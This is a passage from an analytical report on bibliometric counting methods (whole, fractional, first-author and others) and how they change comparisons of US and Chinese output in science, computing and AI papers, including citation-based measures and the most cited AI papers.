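If p is one half, the last term is zero. China's lead is larger than under whole counting if Chinese institutions supply more than half of the authors, and smaller if they supply less than half. Every row of the table uses the same 40 American papers, 60 Chinese papers and 20 joint papers. The modified fractional row assumes that every joint paper has the same mix of authors.

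| Method | United States | China | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 60 | 80 | 20 | 1.33 |
| Equal split between countries | 50 | 70 | 20 | 1.40 |
| Author-level, a quarter of authors in China | 55 | 65 | 10 | 1.18 |
| Author-level, three quarters of authors in China | 45 | 75 | 30 | 1.67 |
| Modified fractional (k = 2), a quarter of authors in China | 57.3 | 70 | 12.7 | 1.22 |
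| Joint papers left out | 40 | 60 | 20 | 1.50 |

Whole counting can therefore overstate or understate a lead. Compared with author-level counting, it doubles China's lead when Chinese institutions supply a quarter of the authors and reduces it by a third when they supply three quarters.

The ratio has a different turning point from the gap. The whole-count and author-level ratios are equal when p is (A + J) ÷ (A + B + 2J), which is the American share of all whole credits. In this example that is 60 ÷ 140, or about 43 percent. If China supplies between 43 and 50 percent of the authors, whole counting overstates the gap but understates the ratio. Two analysts could then draw opposite conclusions from the same papers without either making an arithmetic error.

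Unequal teams can change which country leads. China leads under whole counting whenever B is larger than A, but the United States leads under author-level counting if (1 − 2p)J is larger than B − A. This is possible only if the number of joint papers exceeds China's lead under whole counting. With 40 American-only papers, 50 Chinese-only papers and 20 joint papers, whole counting puts China ahead by 70 to 60. If a fifth of the authors on the joint papers work in China, author-level counting puts the United States ahead by 56 to 54.

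An analyst estimating p should average the Chinese share over papers instead of pooling all the authors. Suppose one joint paper has two authors, another has ten, and one author of each works in China. The shares are 0.5 and 0.1, so p is 0.3. Pooling would give 2 out of 12, or about 0.17, because the ten-author paper would count five times as much as the two-author paper.

The same formula works for first-author counting. In that case p is the proportion of joint papers whose first author works in China.

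### Papers with third countries

American and Chinese researchers also write papers with people in Britain, Germany, Singapore and elsewhere. Whole counting gives a country full credit for those papers, while fractional counting gives it only part. The country with more foreign partners loses more credit, which can change the ranking even when every joint paper is split equally.

Suppose the United States has 100 papers of its own and 30 with third countries, while China has 110 of its own and 14 with third countries. Under whole counting, the United States leads by 130 to 124. If each shared paper has one partner country and the two partners split the credit equally, China leads by 117 to 115.

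Let U be the number of American papers with third countries and V the number of Chinese ones. The United States leads under whole counting and trails under the equal split when:

(U − V) ÷ 2 < B − A < U − V

In the example the three numbers are 8, 10 and 16, so the condition holds. China would lead under both methods if it had 120 papers of its own instead of 110, and the United States would lead under both if China had 105. US–China joint papers don't appear in the condition because an equal split removes the same amount of credit from both countries.

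More generally, when partners supply unequal numbers of authors, the country that leads under whole counting falls behind under fractional counting if it loses more credit than the other country by a margin larger than its lead. In the example, the United States loses 15 credits and China loses 7. The difference of 8 is larger than the American lead of 6, so China moves ahead.

Gauffriau and Larsen provide a way to calculate these losses from published totals. They subtract a country's fractional count from its whole count and divide the result by its number of internationally coauthored papers. This gives the average share of authors on those papers who work abroad, which for the United States in 2001 was 0.51. If h is the proportion of a country's papers that are international and f is that foreign share, then:

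fractional count = whole count × (1 − h × f)

Gauffriau and Larsen observe that the choice of method would not affect any national ranking if h and f were the same for every country. The National Science Board's figures for science and engineering in 2024 put h at 41 percent for the United States and 16 percent for China. If f were one half for both, the United States would keep about 80 percent of its whole count and China 92 percent. If the two countries tied under whole counting, China would then be about 16 percent ahead under fractional counting. Whole counting therefore probably makes the United States look stronger relative to China across science as a whole than fractional counting does. The size of the effect for AI depends on h and f for AI papers, which may differ.

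In a note on its 2018 figures, NCSES takes the difference between whole and fractional counting to mean that US–China papers involve more American authors than Chinese ones. The formulas above show that the totals alone can't establish this, because the difference could come from unequal numbers of authors on US–China papers, from papers with third countries, or from both. Another note in the same publication gives a broader explanation, that the United States is more collaborative than China.

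Egghe, Rousseau and Van Hooydonk describe how a change of counting method can move a country's share of world output and its rank in opposite directions. They compared complete and fractional counting, but the same thing happens between whole counting and the equal split in the example with third countries. If the two countries' 254 papers were the only ones in the world, whole counting would produce 298 credits, because 44 of the papers have two countries. The United States would have 43.6 percent of these credits and rank first. Under the equal split, it would have 45.3 percent of the 254 credits and rank second, behind China, which would have 46.1 percent.

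### Why whole counts add up to more than the number of papers

Under every fractional rule, national credits add up to the number of papers with a known country. Whole credits add up to that number multiplied by the average number of countries per paper. For example, a paper with authors in the United States, China and Canada adds three to the total.

The excess grows as international collaboration increases. Egghe and colleagues mention earlier studies that put it at 7.3 percent in 1988 and 9 percent in 1996, and they attribute the difference to increasing collaboration around the world. If an analyst uses the sum of whole counts to measure the size of world science, science will seem to grow whenever researchers take on more foreign coauthors, even if they publish no more papers.

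Whole counting and an equal split of joint papers give the same gap between the two countries' shares only if both methods use the same denominator. With 40 papers from the US alone, 60 from China alone and 20 joint papers, China leads by 16.7 percentage points under either method when shares are calculated from the 120 papers. Under whole counting, its lead falls to 14.3 points when shares are calculated from the 140 whole credits instead.

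Rates of collaboration have a similar problem. In this example, 20 of the 120 papers are international, so the world rate is 16.7 percent. The American rate is 20 out of 60, or 33 percent, and the Chinese rate is 20 out of 80, or 25 percent. Both countries appear to collaborate more than the world average, even though the example includes only these two countries, because each joint paper counts once in the world rate but is included in both national rates. For this reason, NCSES warns against using the worldwide rate as a benchmark for individual countries. The same double counting raises average citation scores, an effect that Waltman and van Eck call the full counting bonus.

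A counting method can give each paper a total credit of one without being additive, and Gauffriau treats these as separate properties. A method is additive if a group of places receives the same credit whether the analyst adds up their separate credits or counts the group as one place. The review's example is the United Kingdom, which Web of Science records as England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Suppose a paper lists ten "countries", including England, Scotland and Wales. Merging those three leaves eight countries, so under country-level counting the United Kingdom gets 1/8 instead of 3/10, and each of the other countries gets 1/8 instead of 1/10.

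Hong Kong raises the same question in counts of Chinese papers. The table shows the credits for a paper with three authors, one each in Boston, Beijing and Hong Kong.

| Method | United States | Mainland China and Hong Kong, credits added | Mainland China and Hong Kong, counted as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Country-level fractional | 0.33, or 0.50 after merging | 0.67 | 0.50 |
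| Author-level fractional | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Modified fractional (k = 2) | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.82 |

Only the author-level row gives the same result whether China and Hong Kong are credited separately and then added together or treated as a single place. Adding their country-level credits gives them more than they would have received as a single place, although it does not count the paper twice. A reader can therefore regroup published author-level totals, but needs the records to regroup country-level totals.

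## What recounts of the same papers have shown

Several studies have counted the same papers in two or more ways. In every study that covers the United States and China, whole counting favours the United States, because American researchers have more foreign coauthors. It made the American lead look larger when the United States was ahead, and it makes China's lead look smaller now. The size of the effect varies a lot by year and field, and for AI papers it can only be estimated.

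### Seven counts of the Web of Science

Waltman and van Eck used seven rules to count the output of the 25 most productive countries across the 2.46 million articles and reviews in Web of Science from 2009 and 2010. The table gives their totals for China and the United States, which was then well ahead.

| Method | United States | China | Gap | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 693,107 | 265,850 | 427,257 | 2.61 |
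| Author-level fractional | 578,332 | 234,366 | 343,966 | 2.47 |
| Address-level fractional | 580,142 | 232,774 | 347,368 | 2.49 |
| Organisation-level fractional | 578,749 | 232,498 | 346,251 | 2.49 |
| Country-level fractional | 575,285 | 231,744 | 343,541 | 2.48 |
| First author | 567,958 | 241,459 | 326,499 | 2.35 |
| Corresponding author | 576,405 | 237,329 | 339,076 | 2.43 |

Switching from whole to address-level counting cuts the American total by 16 percent and the Chinese total by 12 percent. Whole counting therefore exaggerated the American lead. Compared with author-level counting, it made the gap between the two totals about 24 percent larger, but the ratio of the American total to the Chinese only 6 percent larger.

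Smaller countries with many foreign partners lose far more under fractional counting. Switzerland and Scotland (which Web of Science lists separately from England) each lose 42 percent, while Turkey loses 9 percent. Germany and England lose about 30 percent each and Japan only 14 percent, so Japan rises from fifth place to third.

The choice among fractional rules matters much less. For all 25 countries, the author-level, address-level and organisation-level totals differ by less than 1.5 percent. The largest difference between any two of the six alternatives to whole counting is 6 percent, for Scotland. The rules can give a country very different credit for a single paper, but most of those differences cancel out over hundreds of thousands of papers. For a national total, an analyst can probably use either address-level or author-level data, whichever is easier to get.

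The cancelling isn't complete in the first-author row. China gets about 7,100 more credits (3 percent) by first-author counting than by author-level counting, and the United States gets about 10,400 fewer. The whole difference comes from international papers, on which authors in China were apparently listed first more often than expected from their share of authors, and authors in the United States less often.

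This is evidence against the idea that equal shares give the United States too little credit. NCSES calls the United States a leader in collaboration based on the number of times American authors come first. A country with very many international papers can top that ranking even if its authors come first on a modest proportion of them.

### Corresponding authors

Analysts who use corresponding-author counting assume that the corresponding author's research group led the work. In the Web of Science data, this rule credits the United States with 83 percent of the papers it took part in and China with 89 percent. If that assumption holds, Chinese researchers led a larger share of the papers they took part in than US researchers did.

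*Statistical relationships between corresponding authorship, international coauthorship and citation impact* (de Moya-Anegon, Guerrero-Bote and colleagues, 2018) covers 120 countries in Scopus from 2003 to 2015. It compares each country's share of international papers with the share of its papers for which it supplied the corresponding author. The correlation was −0.97, so countries with a larger share of international papers almost always supplied the corresponding author for a smaller share of their output. This is mostly arithmetic, because a purely domestic paper has a domestic corresponding author. A country that never collaborated abroad would supply the corresponding author for 100 percent of its papers.

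For this reason, De Moya-Anegon and colleagues treat corresponding-author counting as a form of fractional counting, and warn against confusing its statistical effect with real leadership. They also suspect that some countries' figures rose because Scopus added many of their nationally oriented journals, whose authors seldom have foreign partners. To find out whether American or Chinese groups lead more joint work, an analyst would have to look only at the joint papers.

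### The year China overtook the United States

The counting rule matters most when two countries have close paper counts. In *India's rank and global share in scientific research*, Singh, Arora and colleagues (2020) examined why official reports based on the same database ranked India differently. They ranked 20 countries by both methods, using the National Science Board's Scopus data for 2016. Switching from whole to fractional counting moved India up from fifth to third and the United Kingdom down from third to sixth.

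The top two countries also changed places, with the United States leading China by about 57,000 papers under whole counting and trailing it by about 11,000 under fractional counting. International papers made up 36.8 percent of the American total and 20.3 percent of the Chinese one, so fractional counting reduced the American total more. Singh and colleagues put the American reduction at 26.6 percent, but they divide by the fractional count. Divided by the whole count, as is usual for a reduction, it is 21 percent, compared with 9 percent for China.

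By 2018 China led under both whole and fractional counting. The whole counts come from NCSES, and the fractional counts come from IndexMundi's *Scientific and technical journal articles*, an aggregator's copy of US government data. The table below shows them with the 2016 figures and three years from the National Science Board's *S&E articles in computer and information sciences, by region, country, or economy*, which lists both counts for every year from 2000 to 2018. All the figures come from the same edition of the Board's data.

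| Papers | Method | United States | China | Leader and margin | China-to-US ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All science and engineering, 2016 | Whole | 541,080 | 483,862 | US by 57,200 | 0.89 |
| | Fractional | 427,265 | 438,349 | China by 11,100 | 1.03 |
| All science and engineering, 2018 | Whole | 548,847 | 584,407 | China by 35,600 | 1.06 |
| | Fractional | 422,808 | 528,263 | China by 105,500 | 1.25 |
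| Computing, 2007 | Whole | 37,650 | 33,678 | US by 4,000 | 0.89 |
| | Fractional | 32,363 | 31,809 | US by 600 | 0.98 |
| Computing, 2008 | Whole | 36,328 | 48,090 | China by 11,800 | 1.32 |
| | Fractional | 30,749 | 45,742 | China by 15,000 | 1.49 |
| Computing, 2018 | Whole | 42,593 | 76,854 | China by 34,300 | 1.80 |
| | Fractional | 32,373 | 69,932 | China by 37,600 | 2.16 |

Across all fields, China was already ahead of the United States in 2016 by fractional counting, but it moved ahead by whole counting only in 2017 or 2018. The two methods show similar trends, and NCSES describes the difference between them in 2018 as slight, but China's lead is three times as large under fractional counting.

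In another note, attached to a chart in the same publication, NCSES writes that the United States "has a larger number of articles on a whole-count basis", although the agency's own whole counts for 2018 put China ahead. The note may refer only to international papers and could mislead readers if quoted alone.

The date also depends on the version of the database. The Board's later report, which also uses fractional counting, says China overtook the United States in 2017, while the edition in the table already shows China ahead in 2016. NCSES warns that its editions aren't comparable because Scopus keeps adding and correcting records.

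Forecasts of when China would pass the United States differed by much more. A 2011 report from the Royal Society, Britain's national science academy, used Scopus and projected that it would happen by 2013. Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2014), in *The European Union, China, and the United States in the Top-1%*, used whole counts from Web of Science and expected it after 2020.

In computing, China overtook the United States in 2008 under both whole and fractional counting. Its output grew by more than 40 percent that year, far too much for the choice of counting rule to change the result. In 2007, the American lead was about seven times as large under whole counting as under fractional counting.

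The effect of fractional counting on computing papers has grown. For 2000, it lowers the US count by 10 percent and China's by 8 percent, so the choice of method hardly affects the comparison. For 2018, it lowers the US count by 24 percent and China's by 9 percent. By then, American computer scientists had taken on many more foreign coauthors, relative to their output, than Chinese computer scientists had. Across science generally, Waltman and van Eck found that the share of papers with authors in more than one country rose from 4.6 percent in 1981 to 21.5 percent in 2010.

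The counting rule explains only part of the change in these series. China's whole count in computing fell from 75,918 in 2010 to 46,795 in 2015, and its fractional count fell at about the same rate. A plausible cause is a change in the conferences that Scopus covers, though the table includes no explanation.

The ratio of Chinese to US papers also depends on how computer science is defined. Singh and colleagues searched Scopus directly for computer science papers from 2016, using Scopus's own subject labels, and found 77,341 from China and 62,875 from the United States, a ratio of 1.23. The Board's ratio for the same year is 1.43 with whole counts and 1.67 with fractional counts, so changing the subject labels moved the ratio about as far as changing the counting rule did.

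### Counts of AI papers

No published study appears to have counted one set of AI papers by both the whole and fractional methods and compared the American and Chinese results, though the records needed to do so exist. OECD.AI offers whole and fractional counts of the same OpenAlex papers. NCSES publishes both kinds of table for 14 fields of science, including computing, but only whole counts for AI.

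The National Science Board's *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023) gives whole counts of 274,096 AI articles in Scopus for China and 133,601 for the United States from 2003 to 2022. Axios' *The global web of science collaboration is expanding* (2023) reports that 33 percent of American AI publications from those years were internationally coauthored, compared with 16 percent of Chinese ones.

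The average share of foreign authors on those international papers is missing. One reasonable guess is half for each country. Another is the share implied by the 2016 totals for all fields, 57 percent for American papers and 46 percent for Chinese ones.

| AI articles in Scopus, 2003–2022 | United States | China | Gap | China-to-US ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole count, as published | 133,601 | 274,096 | 140,495 | 2.05 |
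| Estimated fractional count, half the authors foreign | 111,600 | 252,200 | 140,600 | 2.26 |
| Estimated fractional count, shares from 2016 | 108,500 | 253,900 | 145,400 | 2.34 |

On these estimates, China leads the United States in AI papers under both whole and fractional counting. Switching from whole to fractional counting removes a similar number of credits from each country, about 22,000 in the first estimate, so the absolute gap barely changes. The United States has the smaller total and so loses a larger proportion of it, which means that whole counting makes the ratio of China's papers to US papers look about a tenth smaller.

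The estimates cover 20 years combined. China's output was much smaller at the start of the period, so the figures for a single recent year could be quite different.

The longest fractional series for AI is Hung's, which uses percentages that OECD.AI calculated from OpenAlex.

| Share of world AI publications | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.9% | 18.3% | 28.7% | 17.0% | 20.6% | 35.9% |
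| United States | 27.6% | 22.9% | 14.9% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| EU27 | 29.5% | 22.3% | 23.0% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 12.4% |
| China-to-US ratio | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1.92 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 2.99 |

In this series, China drew level with the United States between 2005 and 2006 and stayed ahead for a decade. The two countries were almost level again in 2016 and 2017. China's share has grown quickly since 2020. The 2025 figures are provisional because OpenAlex adds some papers late.

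OpenAlex lost many Chinese journals between 2011 and 2016, which probably accounts for some of the dip in the middle of the series, although China's computing total in Scopus fell in the same years. Hung finds a statistical break in China's series at 2012 and links it to the arrival of deep learning and to Chinese investment in AI, but a change in the database could also produce a break at about that time.

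Hung also suggests that part of the American decline comes from researchers leaving universities for companies, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. The count would then show a decline even if American researchers were as productive as before.

Whole counts of AI papers give China a smaller lead than fractional counts do. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, a chart on a public data dashboard, shows China on roughly twice as many AI papers as the United States in 2025. The counting rule may not explain all of the difference between a ratio of two and a ratio of three, because the published counts both use OpenAlex but differ in several other ways.

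| Count | Database | Rule | How it identifies AI papers | Period | China-to-US ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hung | OpenAlex, through OECD.AI | Fractional | Label "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" | 2025, provisional | 3.0 |
| Poleg | OpenAlex | Whole | Main topic in AI, articles only | 2025 | About 2 |
| Stanford HAI | OpenAlex | Whole | Topic classifier, within computer science | 2024 | 2.4 |
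| National Science Board | Scopus | Whole | Mainly the subject category of the journal or conference | 2003–2022 | 2.1 |

The shares in these counts have different meanings. Hung's add up to 100 percent across all countries, but Poleg's may not, because that count divides by the number of AI articles with at least one known country. NCSES's *AI articles, by selected country*, which charts the yearly totals behind the Board's figures, uses an algorithm to classify papers from multidisciplinary journals because the journal's category isn't enough to identify a paper's subject.

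The counting rule alone probably can't raise a ratio of two to three. In computing in 2018, switching from whole to fractional counting raised China's ratio to the United States by a factor of 1.2, which would take Poleg's ratio to about 2.4. To reach 3, the United States would have to lose about 39 percent of its whole count in the switch if China lost 9 percent. The Netherlands lost roughly that much across all fields in 2016, when more than 60 percent of its papers had foreign coauthors. The rest of the difference more likely comes from the definition of AI, the types of document and the date of the data. Stanford HAI and Poleg both use whole counts from OpenAlex, a year apart, yet their ratios differ by about as much as the switch to fractional counting would explain.

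The direction of the trend is better supported. Hung cites a study by Carchiolo and Malgeri that used whole counts, Scopus and 18 keywords and also found China overtaking the United States in AI papers.

### Participation or contribution

Bibliometricians, who study publications statistically, have argued for decades about which counting rule to use when comparing countries. They disagree about what the numbers should measure and what incentives they create.

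Leydesdorff and colleagues chose whole counting to compare the United States, China and the European Union, accepting that its percentages don't add up to 100. They object that fractional counting can make a country seem to perform worse simply because its researchers work more with foreigners. If a team in Ohio adds a colleague in Beijing to a project it would have finished anyway, the American credit for the paper falls, although the Ohio team may have done the same work.

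Waltman and van Eck reply that fractional counting is neutral and that whole counting gives collaboration an unfair advantage. They suggest that a government that wants to reward collaboration should measure it separately.

Whether an equal split is neutral toward collaboration depends on how much work a partnership saves. Suppose an American and a Chinese researcher could each write two papers a year alone. If they write four papers together, an equal split gives each country 2 credits, the same as before, while whole counting gives each country 4. If coordination takes time and they finish only three, the equal split gives each country 1.5, which looks like a penalty, while whole counting still gives each more than it had. The three papers might also be better than the four they would have written separately, but a count of papers can't measure that. Publication records don't show which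 case is typical.

Singh and colleagues defend whole counting for countries on different grounds. They regard the ability to attract foreign partners as a national strength in itself, and argue that fractional counting masks it. Switzerland, for instance, loses 45 percent of its 2016 total under fractional counting. This is a fair objection to a table that contains only fractional counts, but a weaker reason to use whole counts for output, because they don't show whether a country produced many papers itself or contributed to many with foreign partners. Singh and colleagues also suggest reading fractional counts together with the percentage of international papers.

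The first argument for fractional counting is that its credits add up to the number of papers. Hung relies on this to calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which measures how concentrated output is by adding up the squares of countries' shares. The index has risen since 2013, meaning that fewer countries account for more of the world's AI papers. With whole-count shares, more joint papers could raise the index even if each country's proportion of the work stayed the same. Hung calls fractional counting the "gold standard" for this kind of comparison.

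Waltman and van Eck's survey of previous work describes two earlier studies with similar conclusions. Aksnes, Schneider and Gunnarsson compared both methods across countries and found strong arguments for fractional counting. Huang, Lin and Chen preferred fractional or first-author counting in a study of physics.

Waltman and van Eck answer the objection that equal shares are arbitrary by arguing that the errors should mostly cancel over a large set of papers. Their seven-way comparison partly supports this, though the first-author totals suggest a remaining error of 2 or 3 percent for the United States and China.

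They go further and call fractional counting "absolutely essential" for comparing countries or universities. However, their main argument is that whole counting distorts average citation scores across fields. This has little bearing on how to count AI papers, because a plain total involves no such average. They also accept that whole counting validly measures participation, though they doubt that this is useful when fields need comparing. The choice between whole and fractional counts of AI papers therefore has to depend on what the count is meant to measure.

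The choice between whole and fractional counting decides the order mainly between countries of similar size that collaborate to different degrees, such as the United States and China in 2016. In the 2016 data from Singh and colleagues, the whole and fractional rankings of 20 countries have a correlation of 0.947, where 1 would mean identical order. The title of Gauffriau and Larsen's 2005 study, which calls counting methods "decisive for rankings", is therefore a little strong for most countries.

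Henk Moed, a Dutch bibliometrician, recommended in 2005 that analysts use several counting methods together, because each provides different information. Using both whole and fractional counting to compare the United States and China takes little extra work, since both totals come from the same author addresses. In 2018 the US total for science and engineering papers was 94 percent of China's by whole counting and 80 percent by fractional counting.

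## Counting the most cited papers

In a total, a paper that nobody reads counts as much as one that changes its field, so analysts usually use citations to compare the quality of national research. Compared with fractional counting, whole counting makes the American total of papers look better against China's, but it raises China's average citation score more than the American one.

### Field-normalised scores and top shares

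To compare papers across fields and years, analysts divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, so a paper with a score of 2 has twice the average number of citations. A country's mean normalised citation score (MNCS) is the mean of these scores over all its papers.

A few highly cited papers can raise a country's mean citation count far above what most of its papers receive. If nine papers have one citation each and another has 991, the mean is 100. Many analysts therefore use a top-percentile share, such as the percentage of a country's papers that are among the most cited 10 percent in their field and year. All papers that qualify count equally, however many citations they have. If citations were unrelated to nationality, about 10 percent of each country's papers would qualify.

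Both measures describe a country's typical paper and do not depend on how many papers it has. Claims about leadership in AI more often rest on the number of highly cited papers, which depends on total output. A country can have more highly cited papers than another even if they make up a smaller share of its output.

### A world where everyone is above average

Waltman and van Eck use an invented example with four papers, two countries and one field to show how whole counting affects these scores. The papers average five citations, so each paper's normalised score is its citation count divided by five.

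| Paper | Authors in | Citations | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Country A | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Country A | 6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | Country B | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Countries A and B | 10 | 2.0 |

Under whole counting, country A has three papers with a mean score of (0.6 + 1.2 + 2.0) ÷ 3, or 1.27. Country B has two, with a mean of (0.2 + 2.0) ÷ 2, or 1.10. The average paper scores 1, so both countries are above average even though there are no other countries.

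Fractional counting gives each country half of paper 4. Country A's mean becomes (0.6 + 1.2 + 1.0) ÷ 2.5, or 1.12, and country B's becomes (0.2 + 1.0) ÷ 1.5, or 0.80. Weighted by the countries' fractional totals, these scores average exactly 1, as they always do under fractional counting.

The whole-count scores are higher because the most cited paper enters the calculation twice. Weighted by the countries' whole counts, they average 1.20. The excess of 0.20 is the full counting bonus. For n papers, where paper i has a citation score cᵢ and authors in mᵢ countries, the formula is:

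bonus = (m₁c₁ + … + mₙcₙ) ÷ (m₁ + … + mₙ) − (c₁ + … + cₙ) ÷ n

The first part is the average score when each paper is counted once for every country on it. The second part is the ordinary average, with each paper counted once. In the example, this gives 6 ÷ 5 − 4 ÷ 4 = 0.20. The result is the same under every fractional rule, since they all give each paper a total credit of one.

The formula also equals the covariance between m and c divided by the average number of countries per paper. There is therefore no bonus if every paper has the same number of countries, or if papers with more countries have no more citations than the rest. The bonus would be negative if joint papers had fewer citations than domestic ones.

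Within a single field, the bonus does little harm if readers know about it. Country A scores higher than country B under both methods, and A is above average and B below it when both are compared with 1.20 instead of 1. Comparisons across fields are harder to correct. Waltman and van Eck give another example with two fields, X and Y, each with two countries of its own. In field X all the papers have the same number of citations, while in field Y the joint paper has more than the domestic ones. Every country is exactly average for its field, yet whole counting gives the countries in Y a score of 1.10 and those in X only 1.00. Real countries work in a mixture of fields, so whole counting favours those that specialise in fields where joint papers are common and well cited.

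Some researchers keep full credits but avoid the bonus through multiplicative counting, which also counts a paper with two countries twice in the field's average. In the four-paper world, that average rises from 5 citations to 6, and the countries score 1.06 and 0.92. Waltman and van Eck find the idea interesting but object that it gives some papers more weight than others in the average.

### How large the bonus is

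Waltman and van Eck measured the bonus for countries using Web of Science articles and reviews from 2009 and 2010. The table gives the bonus as a percentage of the world average.

| Field | Bonus in mean citation score | Bonus in top-10-percent share |
|---|---|---|
| All fields | 12.6% | 17.1% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 16.7% | 22.6% |
| Life and earth sciences | 12.7% | 19.7% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 10.8% | 13.0% |
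| Mathematics and computer science | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 5.6% | 8.3% |

The bonus varies far more among narrower fields. In mean score, it is 89 percent in general and internal medicine, 70 percent in nuclear physics, and close to zero or negative in organic chemistry.

Going by the last column, the benchmark for a top-10-percent share under whole counting should be about 11.7 percent, the average across countries for all fields, rather than 10 percent. Leydesdorff and colleagues used whole counting but still took 10 percent as the expected value. By that standard, a country with a share of 11 percent looks better than expected, although it is below average.

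The figures for mathematics and computer science are probably the closest guide for AI, but they are old and may well be too low. The bonus generally grew between 1981 and 2010 as international papers became more common.

The bonus is an average over all countries, so it doesn't show who gains most. For the United States and China, the same data give:

| All fields, 2009–2010 | Whole counting | Address-level fractional |
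|---|---|---|
| Mean citation score, United States | 1.34 | 1.30 |
| Mean citation score, China | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Top-10-percent share, United States | 15.0% | 14.5% |
| Top-10-percent share, China | 9.3% | 8.5% |

Fractional counting lowers China's mean score more than that of the United States. The American mean falls so little that the United States climbs from eighth to fourth among the 25 most productive countries, as several European countries with many foreign partners drop below it.

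China's scores are sensitive to the counting rule because its internationally coauthored papers are cited much more often than its domestic ones. Across all fields from 2010 to 2022, CSET found that 33 percent of China's internationally coauthored papers were in the top 10 percent by citations, compared with 10 percent of its other papers. Collaboration may improve the papers, or better researchers may be more likely to find partners abroad. In either case, whole counting gives China full credit for these papers, while fractional counting gives it only partial credit.

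Multiplying each country's total by its top-10-percent share gives the United States about 104,000 highly cited papers and China 24,700 under whole counting, a ratio of 4.2. Fractional counting gives about 84,100 and 19,800, and the ratio is practically the same. The ratio for all papers, by contrast, falls from 2.61 under whole counting to 2.49 under fractional counting. A larger share of US papers were joint, so the United States lost proportionally more credit overall, but China's highly cited papers were more likely to be joint than its papers as a whole.

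### The 100 most cited AI papers

Stanford HAI identifies the 100 most cited AI papers of each year in OpenAlex and credits every country on a paper once. Its chart for 2021 to 2024 shows ten places, and their credits add up to well over 100.

| Year of publication | United States | China | All ten places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 | 144 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 | 128 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 | 119 |
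| 2024 | 46 | 41 | 155 |

The other eight places in 2024 are Hong Kong with 15, Australia with 14, the United Kingdom with 9, Germany with 8, Switzerland with 7, Singapore with 6, Canada with 5 and India with 4. The ten together have 155 credits for at most 100 papers, so at least 55 of the credits are for papers already counted for another place.

The number of joint papers cannot be determined from the credits. The 155 credits are consistent with as few as 7 joint papers, with authors in many of the ten places, or as many as 77, with authors in two places each. Between 0 and 41 papers could be US–China collaborations. Stanford HAI lists the papers in an appendix, so checking the author addresses on all 100 could settle both numbers.

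Stanford HAI presents the rise in China's count from 33 to 41 papers as one of its main findings. Almost all of that rise came in the last year, when China went from 34 papers to 41. But total credits for the ten places shown rose 30 percent that year, so China's share of them fell from 29 percent to 26 percent. Some of China's gain may therefore come from more papers with long lists of countries rather than more work done in China. Only a fractional count of the same 100 papers could show how much.

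The American lead of five papers could also disappear if a few papers in the set were replaced, and Stanford HAI warns that the set changes as citations accumulate.

Hong Kong is listed separately, in third place with 15 papers. Adding these to China's 41 would put China ahead of the United States by 56 to 46, but would count papers with addresses in both Hong Kong and mainland China twice. The correct total is between 41, if all 15 Hong Kong papers also have a mainland address, and 56, if none does. China would rank first if at least six of the 15 had no mainland address. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, redrew Stanford HAI's chart with a note that China includes Hong Kong. Such a chart is accurate only if its maker checked the list of papers for overlap.

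### How much of the highly cited work is shared

One hundred papers is a small set, and CSET has studied much larger ones. Its report *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* covers the top 5 percent of AI papers. China had half as many of these papers as the United States in 2010 and the same number in 2019. Joint US–China papers made up 24 percent of each country's highly cited papers in 2019. The two percentages are equal because the countries' totals are equal and each joint paper counts toward both.

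CSET later repeated the comparison with a different way of finding AI papers and a looser threshold, the top 10 percent. China passed the United States on this measure in 2016. In 2021, US–China papers made up 28 percent of highly cited American papers and about 17 percent of highly cited Chinese papers.

Those two percentages give the ratio between the countries' totals. For every 100 highly cited American papers, 28 were joint. Those 28 were 17 percent of China's total, so China had 28 ÷ 0.17, or about 165. The table shows three ways to count the 28 joint papers.

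| Treatment of US–China papers, 2021 | United States | China | Gap | China-to-US ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole credit to each country | 100 | 165 | 65 | 1.65 |
| Half credit to each country | 86 | 151 | 65 | 1.75 |
| Left out | 72 | 137 | 65 | 1.90 |

The gap between the two countries stays the same because both lose equal credit, but the ratio widens. Together they produced about 237 different papers for every 265 credits.

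The middle row assumes an equal split of each joint paper. If Chinese institutions supplied only a quarter of the authors, the ratio would be about 1.55 and whole counting would overstate China's lead. If they supplied three quarters, it would be about 2.0. The calculation also ignores papers with third countries. Counting those fractionally would probably take more credit from the United States and widen the ratio further. CSET's percentages are also rounded. If the true figures were 27.5 and 17.5, the whole-count ratio would be 1.57, and if they were 28.5 and 16.5, it would be 1.73. That uncertainty is about as large as the difference between whole counting and an equal split, although rounding can't change the order of the three rows.

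CSET counted papers with and without foreign coauthors separately and found that much of China's growth relative to the United States came from those without. Excluding joint papers therefore makes China look stronger in this comparison, even though its joint papers are on average its most cited.

### Where the threshold lies

China's position relative to the United States usually weakens as the measure becomes more selective. In Stanford HAI's whole counts for 2024, China's share of AI papers is 2.4 times the American share. Its share of citations to AI papers is 1.6 times the American share, at 20.6 percent against 12.6 percent. Among the 100 most cited papers, roughly one in every 2,600, the ratio is 0.9, so the United States leads.

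Forecasters have long expected China to pass the United States later in the most cited AI papers than in AI papers overall. The Star's *Researchers* (2019) reported an analysis by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, which found China already ahead in all AI papers. The institute expected China to pass the United States in the most cited half of papers in 2019, the top 10 percent in 2020 and the top 1 percent by 2025. In CSET's data, China passed the United States in the top 10 percent three years before the forecast. The disagreement suggests that the choice of corpus can move a crossover date by several years, as much as moving from one citation threshold to the next can.

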